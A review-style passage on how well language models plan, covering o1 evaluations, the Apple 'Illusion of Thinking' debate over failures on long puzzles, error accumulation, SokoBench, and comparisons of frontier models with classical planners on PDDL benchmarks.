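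Earlier models had almost never recognised an unsolvable problem, so 27% was an improvement. But o1-preview also began to reject solvable problems. With random names, it recognised only 16% of the unsolvable problems and wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible. It sometimes gave strange justifications for its mistakes, in one case counting a goal as achieved because the condition had been true at some point during the plan, though it was false at the end.

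Testing 100 instances cost $42.12 with o1-preview, compared with $1.80 with GPT-4 and $0.44 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An ordinary Blocksworld instance took o1-preview about 40 seconds, while Fast Downward needed about a quarter of a second on a personal computer. *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2025) later presented a case study in which other ways of using extra computation did as well as o1 for the same price. Part of o1's advantage may therefore have come from the amount of computation it used.

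*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) extended the group's evaluation of o1 to scheduling. In 2025, Valmeekam and colleagues reported that although o1 could already reason at length, its results improved again when it was built into a larger system that used additional computation.

In *On The Planning Abilities of OpenAI's o1 Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) at the University of Texas at Austin report large differences between domains, although they tested only about ten problems in each. The o1-preview model solved every problem in Blocksworld and Tyreworld (changing tyres), but none in Barman (mixing cocktails), Floortile (painting a floor without trapping the robots) or Termes (building structures from blocks).

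o1-preview's nearly perfect score in Blocksworld was a poor predictor of its performance in other domains. It broke the rules in every Barman attempt, while in Floortile it usually obeyed them but still couldn't complete the task. In Tyreworld, its success rate fell from 100% to 20% when the researchers replaced the names of the tools and actions with random symbols.

### Which claims applied to all language models?

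The case against language models' ability to plan combined measurements of particular models with claims about language models in general. The low scores came from models ranging from GPT-3 to Llama 3.1, the evidence on self-criticism mainly from GPT-4, and the fine-tuning result from GPT-3. The later success of o1 does not cast doubt on these measurements, but they could not show how a model with different training would perform.

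Kambhampati and colleagues made a much broader claim, that auto-regressive language models, which produce text one token after another, "cannot, by themselves, do planning or self-verification". The very low scores on disguised problems supported this claim for the models of the time. The argument that such a model takes constant time to produce each token was meant to cover future models as well, but it doesn't rule out planning by a model that writes out long reasoning before answering.

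After testing o1-preview, the group classified it as a "Large Reasoning Model" and described it as an approximate reasoner, unlike earlier models, which it considered approximate retrievers. This distinction preserved the original claim for the older kind of model. Whether o1 is a counterexample to the broader claim depends partly on how it works, which outside researchers could not inspect. If it simply produces one token after another, the main obstacle for earlier models was probably their training or lack of long reasoning rather than token-by-token generation itself. The success of later reasoning models, some of which rivalled classical planners by 2026, makes this explanation more likely.

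The group's point about guarantees does not depend on any model's score. Both GPT-3 and o1-preview could produce a wrong plan, no matter how often they had been right before. In a domain with formally specified rules, a validator can catch invalid plans with very little computation.

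## The 2025 dispute over why models fail on long puzzles

Reasoning models such as o1 solved most small planning problems but still failed on larger ones. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued that these failures revealed a basic limit on the models' ability to reason. The Guardian and The Wall Street Journal covered the paper soon after it appeared. Critics replied that the tests were flawed, and the researchers later revised the paper to answer some of these critics. Much of the dispute was about whether the models couldn't find a solution or knew how to solve the puzzle but made mistakes while writing the solution out.

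### Apple's four puzzles

Shojaee and colleagues used puzzles partly because they suspected that questions from mathematics benchmarks had leaked into training data. People scored higher on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics contest, than on the 2024 edition, but models scored lower. One explanation is that the models had already seen some of the 2024 questions. Puzzles also let a researcher make a problem longer without changing its rules. The group chose four:

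- **Tower of Hanoi.** Moving n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- **Checker Jumping.** Red and blue checkers stand in a line, n of each, with one empty square between the two colours. They have to swap sides without moving backwards, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing.** Actors and their agents, n of each, have to cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
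- **Blocks World.** The blocks start in two stacks and have to end up in one, in an interleaved order, with room for only one other stack.

The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. They collected 25 answers from each model for each puzzle size and allowed Claude and the DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens per answer. A simulator checked every move, and any legal solution counted.

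When both kinds of model had the same number of tokens, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models on the smallest puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored close to zero on the largest. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' scores began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, until near the size where their accuracy collapsed. They then began to write less, although they were mostly well below the token limit. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign that the models could not use extra computation on harder problems.

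"The Illusion of Thinking" also tested models with a solution algorithm in the prompt for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, so that they would only have to carry it out. Accuracy did not improve, and it collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The Checker Jumping result is less clear because that algorithm tries possible moves and backtracks when it gets stuck, so a model following it still has to search. The Tower of Hanoi algorithm determines every move, but it is recursive. To move ten disks, it first calls itself to move nine, then eight, and so on, so the model has to keep track of up to ten unfinished calls at once.

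Across puzzles, the number of moves required poorly predicted difficulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. It made about 100 correct moves in the ten-disk tower before its first mistake, but only about four in River Crossing.

Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the models had seen fewer examples of River Crossing in training. They thought it unlikely that River Crossing was harder, because an 11-move crossing has a far smaller search space than a 255-move Hanoi solution. But the size of the search space matters little in the Tower of Hanoi, where a simple rule gives every move. River Crossing with three pairs has no such rule, so the solver has to choose who crosses each time and check that everyone is safe on both banks and in the boat.

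### Were the answers too long?

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the models had stopped because the answers were too long. In a replication posted on Twitter, a model broke off a Tower of Hanoi solution "to avoid making this too long". A program that accepts only complete lists of moves scores such an answer the same as a failure to solve the puzzle.

A Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens in the required format. A 12-disk puzzle therefore needs about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the 64,000-token limit, but a 13-disk puzzle needs about 82,000. Apple's researchers dropped all Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks from the revised paper.

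The full list of moves for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens, so the token limit does not explain the collapse at around that size. An earlier version of Lawsen's comment seemed to explain it by putting the limit at six or seven disks, but that calculation assumed that models wrote out the complete list of moves again at every step. After readers pointed out that models don't do this, Lawsen corrected the calculation and argued instead that models misjudge how much they can write and stop too soon.

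In reply, Shojaee and colleagues pointed to where the first wrong move occurred. With eight disks, it typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves, and with ten disks, within about the first 100 of 1,023. A model that had merely stopped early would have left a correct but incomplete list of moves.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. Each request began from the position the previous answer had reached, so no single answer had to be long. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. The results were worse when two copies of the model took turns, with problems starting at four disks. In most of these trials, the copies made only legal moves but went back and forth without finishing.

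That study tested one model, with ten trials per setting. Restarting partway through may also have made the task harder, because the model had to work out each time how far the solution had got. Even so, the results suggest that the length of the answers was not the only problem.

Claude Opus, a model made by Anthropic, wrote most of Lawsen's comment, and Lawsen would have listed the model as first author if the preprint server's rules had allowed it. Lawsen contributed the main idea and ran the experiments. He says that the wrong assumption about repeated lists came from a person who had read a draft, though many readers blamed the comment's mistakes on the model. In another error, the text gave 5 tokens per move while the formulas used 10. The reference list also gives Apple's paper the identifier of a different paper, about DeepSeek-R1.

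### River crossings with no solution

Lawsen was right that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, which was a more serious flaw. Apple's researchers used a three-person boat whenever there were more than three pairs. Six or more pairs can never get across with that boat, so the models scored zero on those puzzles.

The revised paper leaves these cases out. It says the puzzle changes considerably at six pairs, where it requires a four-person boat, but doesn't plainly say that the original versions were impossible. Shojaee and colleagues argue that their conclusion still holds because the models mostly failed starting at three pairs, where a solution exists.

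Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable crossings. It reliably solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs and a boat that held four, and did worst with five pairs and a boat that held three.

The puzzle with 100 pairs is long but easy. Two pairs cross together, one pair brings the boat back and collects another, and this repeats until everyone is across, which takes 197 trips. Every actor stays with their own agent throughout, so the safety rule is never broken. A boat for three cannot hold two pairs, so pairs have to split up, and the solver must find one of the few safe ways to do it. The success with 100 pairs therefore shows that the model could repeat a simple routine accurately for a long time, but it is weak evidence that the model can search.

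Gemini 2.5 Pro also had little trouble with the solvable crossings that used a two-person boat, the size Apple's researchers used for three pairs. The early failures in Apple's tests may therefore reflect the models they used rather than reasoning models in general.

### Writing a program instead

Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. That solution has 32,767 moves, but the models needed fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen reports "very high accuracy" without giving figures and says there were too few trials for reliable statistics.

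Apple's researchers had deliberately not allowed programs. They compared this to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand. Software could produce the answer at once, but the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the students understand the method. The researchers also noted that programs for these puzzles probably appear in the training data.

Writing a program for 15 disks is no harder than writing one for three, because the same few lines work for any number. A model could also have remembered a correct program instead of working it out. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the models failed at eight disks because they lacked a method. They could state the method, and they usually followed it for dozens of moves before making a mistake.

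### How small errors add up

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) proposed that the models in Apple's study failed at execution (carrying out the steps) rather than planning (deciding which steps to take). A model that knows the whole plan can still make a mistake somewhere in a long sequence.

Like Dziri and colleagues, they start from the probability pⁿ of completing n steps without a mistake, and they add the assumption that the model never corrects an error. To find the length H at which the chance of success falls to 50%, set p^H = 0.5 and solve for H:

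H = ln 0.5 / ln p.

| Accuracy per step | Length at 50% success |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% would barely change its score on a test of single steps, but it would make the model equally reliable on tasks ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that short tests can give a false impression that progress is slowing.

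The formula also helps explain why accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi falls so suddenly. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so even a constant error rate per move produces a steep drop.

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
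| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

A model with 99% accuracy per move would seem to collapse between six and eight disks, although its ability to make a single move had not changed. A sudden drop is therefore poor evidence about how a model reasons. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, however, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) predicted that genuine reasoning would decline gradually and that reliance on superficial patterns would produce an abrupt collapse. They tested newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, on nine adjustable puzzles and found sharp drops at sizes that varied with the model and the puzzle. But the formula above, which they also give for the Tower of Hanoi, predicts an abrupt collapse for any model that makes occasional mistakes.

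Apple's results suggest that the error rate per move rose with the size of the puzzle rather than staying constant. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi almost every time. If "almost every time" means 95%, its accuracy per move was about 99.8%. At that rate it should have solved about two-thirds of the eight-disk puzzles, but it solved almost none. It also sometimes failed within 50 moves on 12 disks, even though it had made more than 100 correct moves on ten. With a constant error rate, the first mistake would tend to come at about the same point in both.

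Apple's researchers considered a related explanation, that the mistakes came from randomness in how models choose tokens. They tested DeepSeek-R1 with temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, at zero, so that the model always picked the most probable token. It still collapsed. It solved none of the eight-disk Hanoi puzzles, compared with 18% at the normal setting, and in Blocks World it collapsed at four blocks, where it normally solved 44%.

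Random sampling was therefore not the main cause. The experiment does not rule out other accumulating errors, because a model at temperature zero can still assign the highest probability to a wrong move. It will then make that mistake every time, which may be why some randomness helped.

### Execution without planning

To study execution separately, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning. The model receives a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the researchers name a word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The list supplies all the knowledge the model needs, and the named words serve as the plan.

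They tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. For a model with constant 99% accuracy per turn, that chance would not have fallen to 50% until turn 69. Larger models lasted longer, even though most of the smaller ones could already do single steps easily.

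Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model correctly updated its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the decline was not just earlier mistakes carried forward.

The conversation could have become too long for the models to handle well, or their earlier mistakes could have made new ones more likely. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100.

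Even when the history contained no errors, the smaller models were less accurate on turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect. When the history contained errors, accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, even in the largest models. The researchers call this self-conditioning. It may happen because language models learn to continue a text in the way it has gone so far, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

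The effect disappeared when the Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce a correct answer instead of a likely continuation. The history may also have influenced them less because it left out their earlier reasoning. The researchers found that the models did not refer back to previous answers. Models without reasoning also improved when they could see only the most recent turns. Prompting models to check their earlier totals gave mixed results, partly because the checks used up space in the conversation.

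It isn't clear how far self-conditioning explains Apple's results. Sinha and colleagues showed that reasoning protects a model from the effects of its mistakes in earlier turns. Apple also tested reasoning models, but they wrote each solution in one long answer, so any earlier mistakes were in that same answer.

Reasoning also increased how much a model could do in a single turn. The researchers measured the largest number of additions each model could complete with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 could complete no more than six.

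| Model, with reasoning | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it made roughly one mistake in 10,000 steps. One limitation of this test is that numbers can be added in any order, so in principle a model could do much of the work in parallel. In a second version, the models multiplied chains of small matrices, which is harder to do in parallel. Reasoning again made a large difference.

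The execution account fits the Tower of Hanoi best, because the models followed a correct plan there for many moves before they failed. It is less convincing for River Crossing, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong after about four moves. A model that fails so early may never have had a working plan. The account also doesn't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles became harder.

### A million moves without an error

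If execution is the main obstacle in the Tower of Hanoi, a system that catches individual mistakes should be able to solve much larger towers. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) built such a system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* and solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. It used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not use extended reasoning.

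Each call to the model covered a single move. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. The system then passed that position to a fresh call. The prompt therefore never included a long history, and the previous move showed whether to move the smallest disk next.

The system asked for each move at least three times and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of every other. Suppose each vote is correct with probability p, and all the wrong votes agree with each other, which is the worst case. The correct answer then wins a lead of k votes with probability

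pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the chance of accepting a wrong move is about one in a billion. A million-move solution would then fail about once in a thousand attempts. Without voting, the same model would make about a thousand mistakes in each attempt. The required lead, k, grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only slightly more votes per step.

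This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but they were partly correlated. A few moves had unusually high error rates for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The system reduced the correlation by discarding badly formatted answers and any longer than 750 tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

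Meyerson and colleagues also found that the error rate per move stayed about the same as they added disks, whereas it seems to have risen in Apple's tests. The two groups tested different models, but the contrast suggests that the difficulty in Apple's tests came from keeping track of a long solution, not from the larger tower itself.

Dividing the task into short requests was not enough on its own, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had failed at about eight disks when it produced a few moves at a time. Voting alone may not be enough either, since Sinha and colleagues found that majority votes helped only slightly in their addition task, possibly because the model could still see its earlier mistakes. The million-move system combined both methods with a supplied strategy.

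Meyerson and colleagues say they tested execution, not insight. The strategy in the prompt works for any even number of disks and determines every move, so the model never had to search. The result shows that software can make an unreliable model carry out a known procedure over a very long sequence of moves. It doesn't show that the same approach would work on a puzzle like Sokoban, where nobody can supply a simple rule for the next move.

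### SokoBench: planning or counting?

In *SokoBench*, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) tried to test long plans in Sokoban while keeping everything else simple. Each puzzle is a straight corridor with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box in between. If the player starts on square 1 and the goal is on square 30, the only efficient solution is to move 28 times in the same direction.

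The corridors ranged from 5 to 100 squares in steps of five, and the researchers used each length in four orientations. They tested DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B eight times on each of the 80 maps, with a limit of 32,768 tokens for the GPT models. Accuracy declined consistently once a solution needed more than about 25 moves, and all three models failed on the longest corridors. Unlike Apple's researchers, Monti and colleagues found no drop in reasoning effort. The models wrote more as the corridors grew, and on long corridors they often repeated themselves until they reached the token limit.

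According to the preprint, this decline suggests "a fundamental constraint on forward planning capacity". But a corridor requires almost no planning, because it offers no choices. The model mainly has to work out the corridor's length and write the letter for one direction the right number of times. The map shows the corridor as a long row of identical characters, and Monti and colleagues themselves believe that miscounting was the main reason for failure.

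The scoring made the test depend even more on counting, because an answer had to match the correct sequence exactly. A model that wrote one move too many scored zero, even though it would already have solved the level in an ordinary game.

A second experiment with GPT-5-mini supports the counting explanation. The researchers supplied the rules of Sokoban in PDDL, so the model only had to describe the particular corridor for a classical planner to solve. This improved the results only modestly. Only seven of the 320 runs had PDDL syntax errors. Much more often, the description was valid but did not match the map. The planner then found a correct plan for the wrong corridor, and that plan was often too short to get the box to the goal.

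In the preprint, Monti and colleagues concluded that the small benefit from tools suggested "inherent architectural limitations". In the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, they report the same decline beyond 25 moves but interpret it more cautiously, attributing it to errors that accumulate when a model writes its answer in a single pass and cannot recover from them. They also replace the remark about architecture with the narrower claim that more computation when answering may not be enough to overcome problems with counting characters and keeping track of long but simple sequences.

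The journal version fits the evidence better, because a general limit of about 25 steps is hard to reconcile with the hundreds of additions that several reasoning models completed in a single turn. The claim about accumulating errors may not explain every failure either. In the experiment with the planner, GPT-5-mini often got the corridor wrong before there was a plan to carry out.

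## Frontier models against classical planners, 2025 and 2026

Much of the 2025 dispute concerned puzzles that a simple rule can solve. Corrêa and colleagues instead used eight domains from the 2023 planning competition, and some instances were too large for any classical planner they ran. In the first version of their study, from November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 205 of 360 instances and the planner LAMA solved 204. In the 2026 revision, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 and the best classical planner solved 234. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, solved none.

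Slightly older models had done much worse than classical planners. In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, Goebel and Zips (2025) gave nine models 93 problems from planning competitions held between 2000 and 2014. The two best models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning, each solved 63%, while the classical planner Fast Downward failed on only two problems.

### How the test worked

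Corrêa and colleagues generated 45 new instances in each domain, with about the same range of sizes as the competition's. They gave each model the domain and the instance in PDDL, a checklist of common mistakes, and two solved examples from other domains. The model had one attempt and no tools, and VAL checked every plan. LAMA had 30 minutes per instance on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory, and stopped at the first plan it found.

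The new instances, the validator and the strong planner used for comparison all follow the guidelines in *Make Planning Research Rigorous Again!* by Katz, Kokel and colleagues. They complain that studies of language models often use unreliable checks, unsuitable baselines and problems the models may have seen.

The next table gives the number of instances solved in the first version of the study.

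| Domain | Task | Largest instance | LAMA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts | 474 spanners | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, allowing for allergies | 284 children | 18 | 38 | 38 |
| Miconic | Carry passengers in an elevator | 470 passengers | 45 | 23 | 35 |
| Transport | Deliver packages by road | 49 vehicles | 33 | 22 | 27 |
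| Blocksworld | Rearrange blocks | 477 blocks | 28 | 21 | 21 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto storage squares | 78 boxes | 21 | 9 | 15 |
| Rovers | Collect samples and images on a planet | 29 rovers | 34 | 6 | 14 |
| Floortile | Paint a pattern on a floor | 899 tiles | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | | | 204 | 155 | 205 |

### Search or a general recipe?

GPT-5's near-tie with LAMA depends on two domains. GPT-5 solved 50 more instances than LAMA across Spanner and Childsnack, and 49 fewer across the other six domains. A different choice of domains could easily have produced a clear winner. In the revised study, models again led in Spanner and Childsnack but trailed in Rovers, Miconic and Sokoban.

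Spanner problems can be easy for a language model but hard for a planner. A worker walks along a one-way path, picking up single-use spanners to tighten nuts at a gate at the end. The solution is to pick up every spanner before moving on. A planner that uses the delete relaxation treats a used spanner as if it still works, so its estimate doesn't favor carrying more than one. It keeps sending the worker to the gate with too few spanners, and the worker can't go back. GPT-5 solved all 45 instances, while the longest plan that LAMA found had only 21 actions.

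Miconic can also be solved with a simple recipe, by fetching each passenger and taking them to their floor. It was GPT-5's third-best domain, and GPT-5 trailed LAMA there only because LAMA solved every instance. The instances GPT-5 failed required no search, but LAMA's longest plan had 1,438 actions, so a model had many chances to make a mistake. The Rovers results are harder to interpret. A planner can solve Rovers one goal at a time, but the instance files contain long lists of which routes each rover can use and which targets are visible from where. Poor results could come from losing track of these details.

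Sokoban is the best test of search in this set because it has no known general strategy. The best planner solved 22 of the 45 instances, and no model solved more than 15. Solving a third of the instances suggests some ability to look ahead, though the smallest had only one box.

Several of the models' valid plans had more than 500 actions, but long plans aren't necessarily difficult to find. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) gives the example of Gripper, a domain where a robot carries balls between rooms and long plans repeat a simple pattern. The results are therefore strong evidence that the models can find or remember a procedure and follow it accurately, but much weaker evidence that they can search through many alternatives.

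### The same problems with random names

Corrêa and colleagues also replaced every name in the PDDL files with a random string.

| System | Original names | Random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Best classical planner | 234 | 234 | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 | −6% |

These losses are much smaller than those of earlier models on Mystery Blocksworld, but GPT-5's score still fell in every domain. The largest proportional drops were in Floortile (from 10 to 3), Sokoban (15 to 7) and Blocksworld (21 to 12), and the smallest were in Childsnack (38 to 33) and Spanner (45 to 38). Familiar names may therefore matter less when the solution method is very simple, although the numbers are small and Blocksworld doesn't fit the pattern well.

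With random names, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved slightly fewer instances overall, but the change varied widely by domain. It solved 14 fewer instances in Miconic and 13 fewer in Childsnack, but seven more in Blocksworld and nine more in Spanner. Random names shouldn't make a problem easier, so some of these changes are probably due to chance. The model also reasoned at greater length, which may have helped. With one attempt per instance and this much variation, Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 instances over the best planner is too small to show which is better.

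Recognising a disguised domain made little difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro's results. The model had a net loss of seven instances in the four domains it recognised and seven in the four it didn't, which is strong evidence against the idea that it had to identify a domain and recall a method for solving it.

Less direct recall is still possible. All eight domains were public before these models existed, and a model trained on similar problems might apply the same method without identifying the domain.

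Training on a particular family of problems can produce very high scores. In *LLM Planning Success*, Sturtevant reports training language models to solve at least 99% of problems in families such as the Tower of Hanoi and variants of Blocksworld. The models generalised in some cases but not in others. Corrêa and colleagues did not include domains with new rules, so their results can't distinguish the effect of such training from a broader ability.

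### Newer models and shortest plans

Corrêa and colleagues counted any valid plan as a success, so their results provide little evidence about optimal planning. *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (October 2026) asked seven models for the shortest complete solution to each sliding puzzle, without tools or feedback. Most of the models were newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model gave 960 answers in the main test, three for each board.

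| Model | Execution | Coordination | Economy (1 is best) | Average gap in moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 100% | 100% | 0.83 | 8.3 |
| Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 0.81 | 9.7 |
| Opus 5.5 | 100% | 100% | 0.75 | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.3% | 85.0% | 0.56 | 28.4 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 98.2% | 85.7% | 0.54 | 30.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95.2% | 63.0% | 0.63 | 19.1 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 96.6% | 58.0% | 0.62 | 19.8 |

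OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 made no errors on the first two measures, but their plans were longer than necessary. Even Astra's plans were, on average, about eight moves longer than the shortest ones. Luna and Haiku 4.5 scored higher for economy than Sol and Sonnet 5.5, despite doing worse on coordination. This may be because the economy score includes only successful plans, in which case the weaker models' averages would come mostly from easier boards.

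The strongest models of 2026 can therefore solve these puzzles very reliably without solving them optimally.

Newer models have done much worse on some other planning tasks. *MindTopo* (September 2026) tests models on spatial problems involving properties such as enclosure, order and knots. GPT-6 Astra averaged highest on its planning tasks, at 50%. It solved 82% of the easy ones, compared with almost 100% for people, but only 18% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 20%.

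Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rivals classical planners on PDDL problems, averaged 4% on MindTopo's planning tasks. It averaged 19% on the tasks that required spatial reasoning but no planning, so its difficulties may have begun with understanding the layout. A PDDL file lists every relevant fact and action, so a good score on PDDL problems doesn't show that a model can work these out itself.

### Elementary questions in ACPBench Hard

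A planner has to answer many small questions during its search, such as which actions are legal and what each one changes. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) tests models on eight types of question like these. It has ten questions of each type for each of 13 domains, 1,040 in total, and a program to mark each type. The table gives results for three reasoning models.

| Question | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT OSS 120B |
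|---|---|---|---|
| List every action that is legal now | 44% | 5% | 0% |
| State what an action changes | 89% | 77% | 79% |
| Name a fact that can never become true | 66% | 24% | 68% |
| Name an action that can never become legal | 12% | 1% | 13% |
| Find the first illegal action in a sequence | 26% | 53% | 70% |
| Remove unnecessary actions from a plan | 46% | 52% | 5% |
| Name a landmark, a fact every plan must make true | 56% | 20% | 49% |
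| Choose an action that begins a shortest plan | 80% | 36% | 78% |

Kokel and colleagues conclude that even the best models have "a very long way to go" before they can plan reliably. However, the 15 models they tested date from 2024 to August 2025 and do not include GPT-5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The output limit was also very low, at 1,000 tokens, or 4,000 for the GPT OSS models. DeepSeek-R1 often writes pages of reasoning about a simple problem, and it scored below DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart, on six of the eight question types. It probably ran out of space before answering many questions.

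A model got no credit for a list of legal actions if it missed one. With partial credit, o1-preview would have scored 57% on that question instead of 44%. When o1-preview failed to find the first illegal action in a sequence, its answer was off by one position 86% of the time, which may reflect a problem with counting.

These results are compatible with the long valid plans that newer models produce. A model following a recipe needs to name only one legal action at each step, but a systematic search program needs every legal action, because a missing one could be the one that leads to the goal. A model could therefore plan well by recipe and still be a poor component of a search program.

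### Guarantees and cost

A validator can reject a language model's invalid plans, but it can't make the model complete, meaning certain to find a plan whenever one exists. The model's failure to find a plan is therefore very weak evidence that there is none, whereas an exhaustive search can determine whether one exists.

Many planning researchers still consider this lack of reliability decisive. Lipovetzky (2025) told a workshop that reasoning models "still can't plan reliably" and need formal reasoning tools. In one of his test questions, a farmer and a sheep must cross a river in a boat that holds one person and one animal. They can cross together in one trip, but the wording resembles a well-known puzzle that requires several.

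Language models also use far more computing power. LAMA ran on one CPU core, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs an estimated 1,000 GiB or more of GPU memory. Corrêa and colleagues paid about $100 to test GPT-5 and $9 to test DeepSeek-R1. If those sums cover both versions of all 360 instances, each attempt cost about 14 cents with GPT-5 and a little over one cent with DeepSeek-R1. That may be trivial for a single important plan, but it adds up for a system that makes thousands a day. GPT-5 always answered within LAMA's 30-minute limit.

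### Models that write planners

A language model that writes plans directly has to start again with every instance. Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026), in *Planning in the LLM Era*, argue that it should instead write a program that solves a whole family of problems. People can test the program before using it, and it then runs cheaply without the model. They describe three ways of doing this:

- The model writes the parts of a search program, such as the code that lists the possible next states and checks whether the goal holds. It can also write a heuristic for the domain.
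- The model translates a description in ordinary language into PDDL, and an existing planner does the rest.
- The model writes a policy, a program that chooses the actions directly for any instance in the domain.

Corrêa's research group has tested the first method with heuristics. Each model writes 25 candidate heuristics for a domain, and the researchers keep the one that does best on training instances. A simple Python planner then uses it to search. The group's online leaderboard covers the same eight domains, with 90 instances in each. With GPT-5's heuristics, the planner solved 450 of the 720 instances. Fast Downward Stone Soup, a strong portfolio planner, solved 448, and LAMA solved 396.

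The next table compares the two ways of using GPT-5. The two sets of instances differ but seem about equally difficult, since LAMA's success rates on them are within three percentage points of each other in every domain except Floortile.

| Domain | GPT-5 writes the plan | GPT-5 writes a heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 47% | 88% |
| Childsnack | 84% | 68% |
| Floortile | 22% | 13% |
| Miconic | 78% | 100% |
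| Rovers | 31% | 44% |
| Sokoban | 33% | 33% |
| Spanner | 100% | 76% |
| Transport | 60% | 78% |
| All eight | 57% | 63% |

The heuristics did much better than the plans GPT-5 wrote itself in Blocksworld, Miconic and Transport. This suggests that GPT-5 often understood what to do in these domains but made mistakes writing out long plans. Sokoban was no easier with a heuristic. In Spanner and Childsnack, GPT-5 did better by writing the plan itself, perhaps because following a fixed procedure avoids the search.

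Jiang, Huang and colleagues found in *Language Model Planners do not Scale, but do Formalizers?* that models can handle much larger problems when they write input for a solver than when they plan directly. With a solver, some remained perfectly accurate on Blocksworld problems with as many as 10¹⁶⁵ possible states, or roughly 100 blocks. The method fails if the model describes the problem incorrectly, as GPT-5-mini often did with the corridors in SokoBench.

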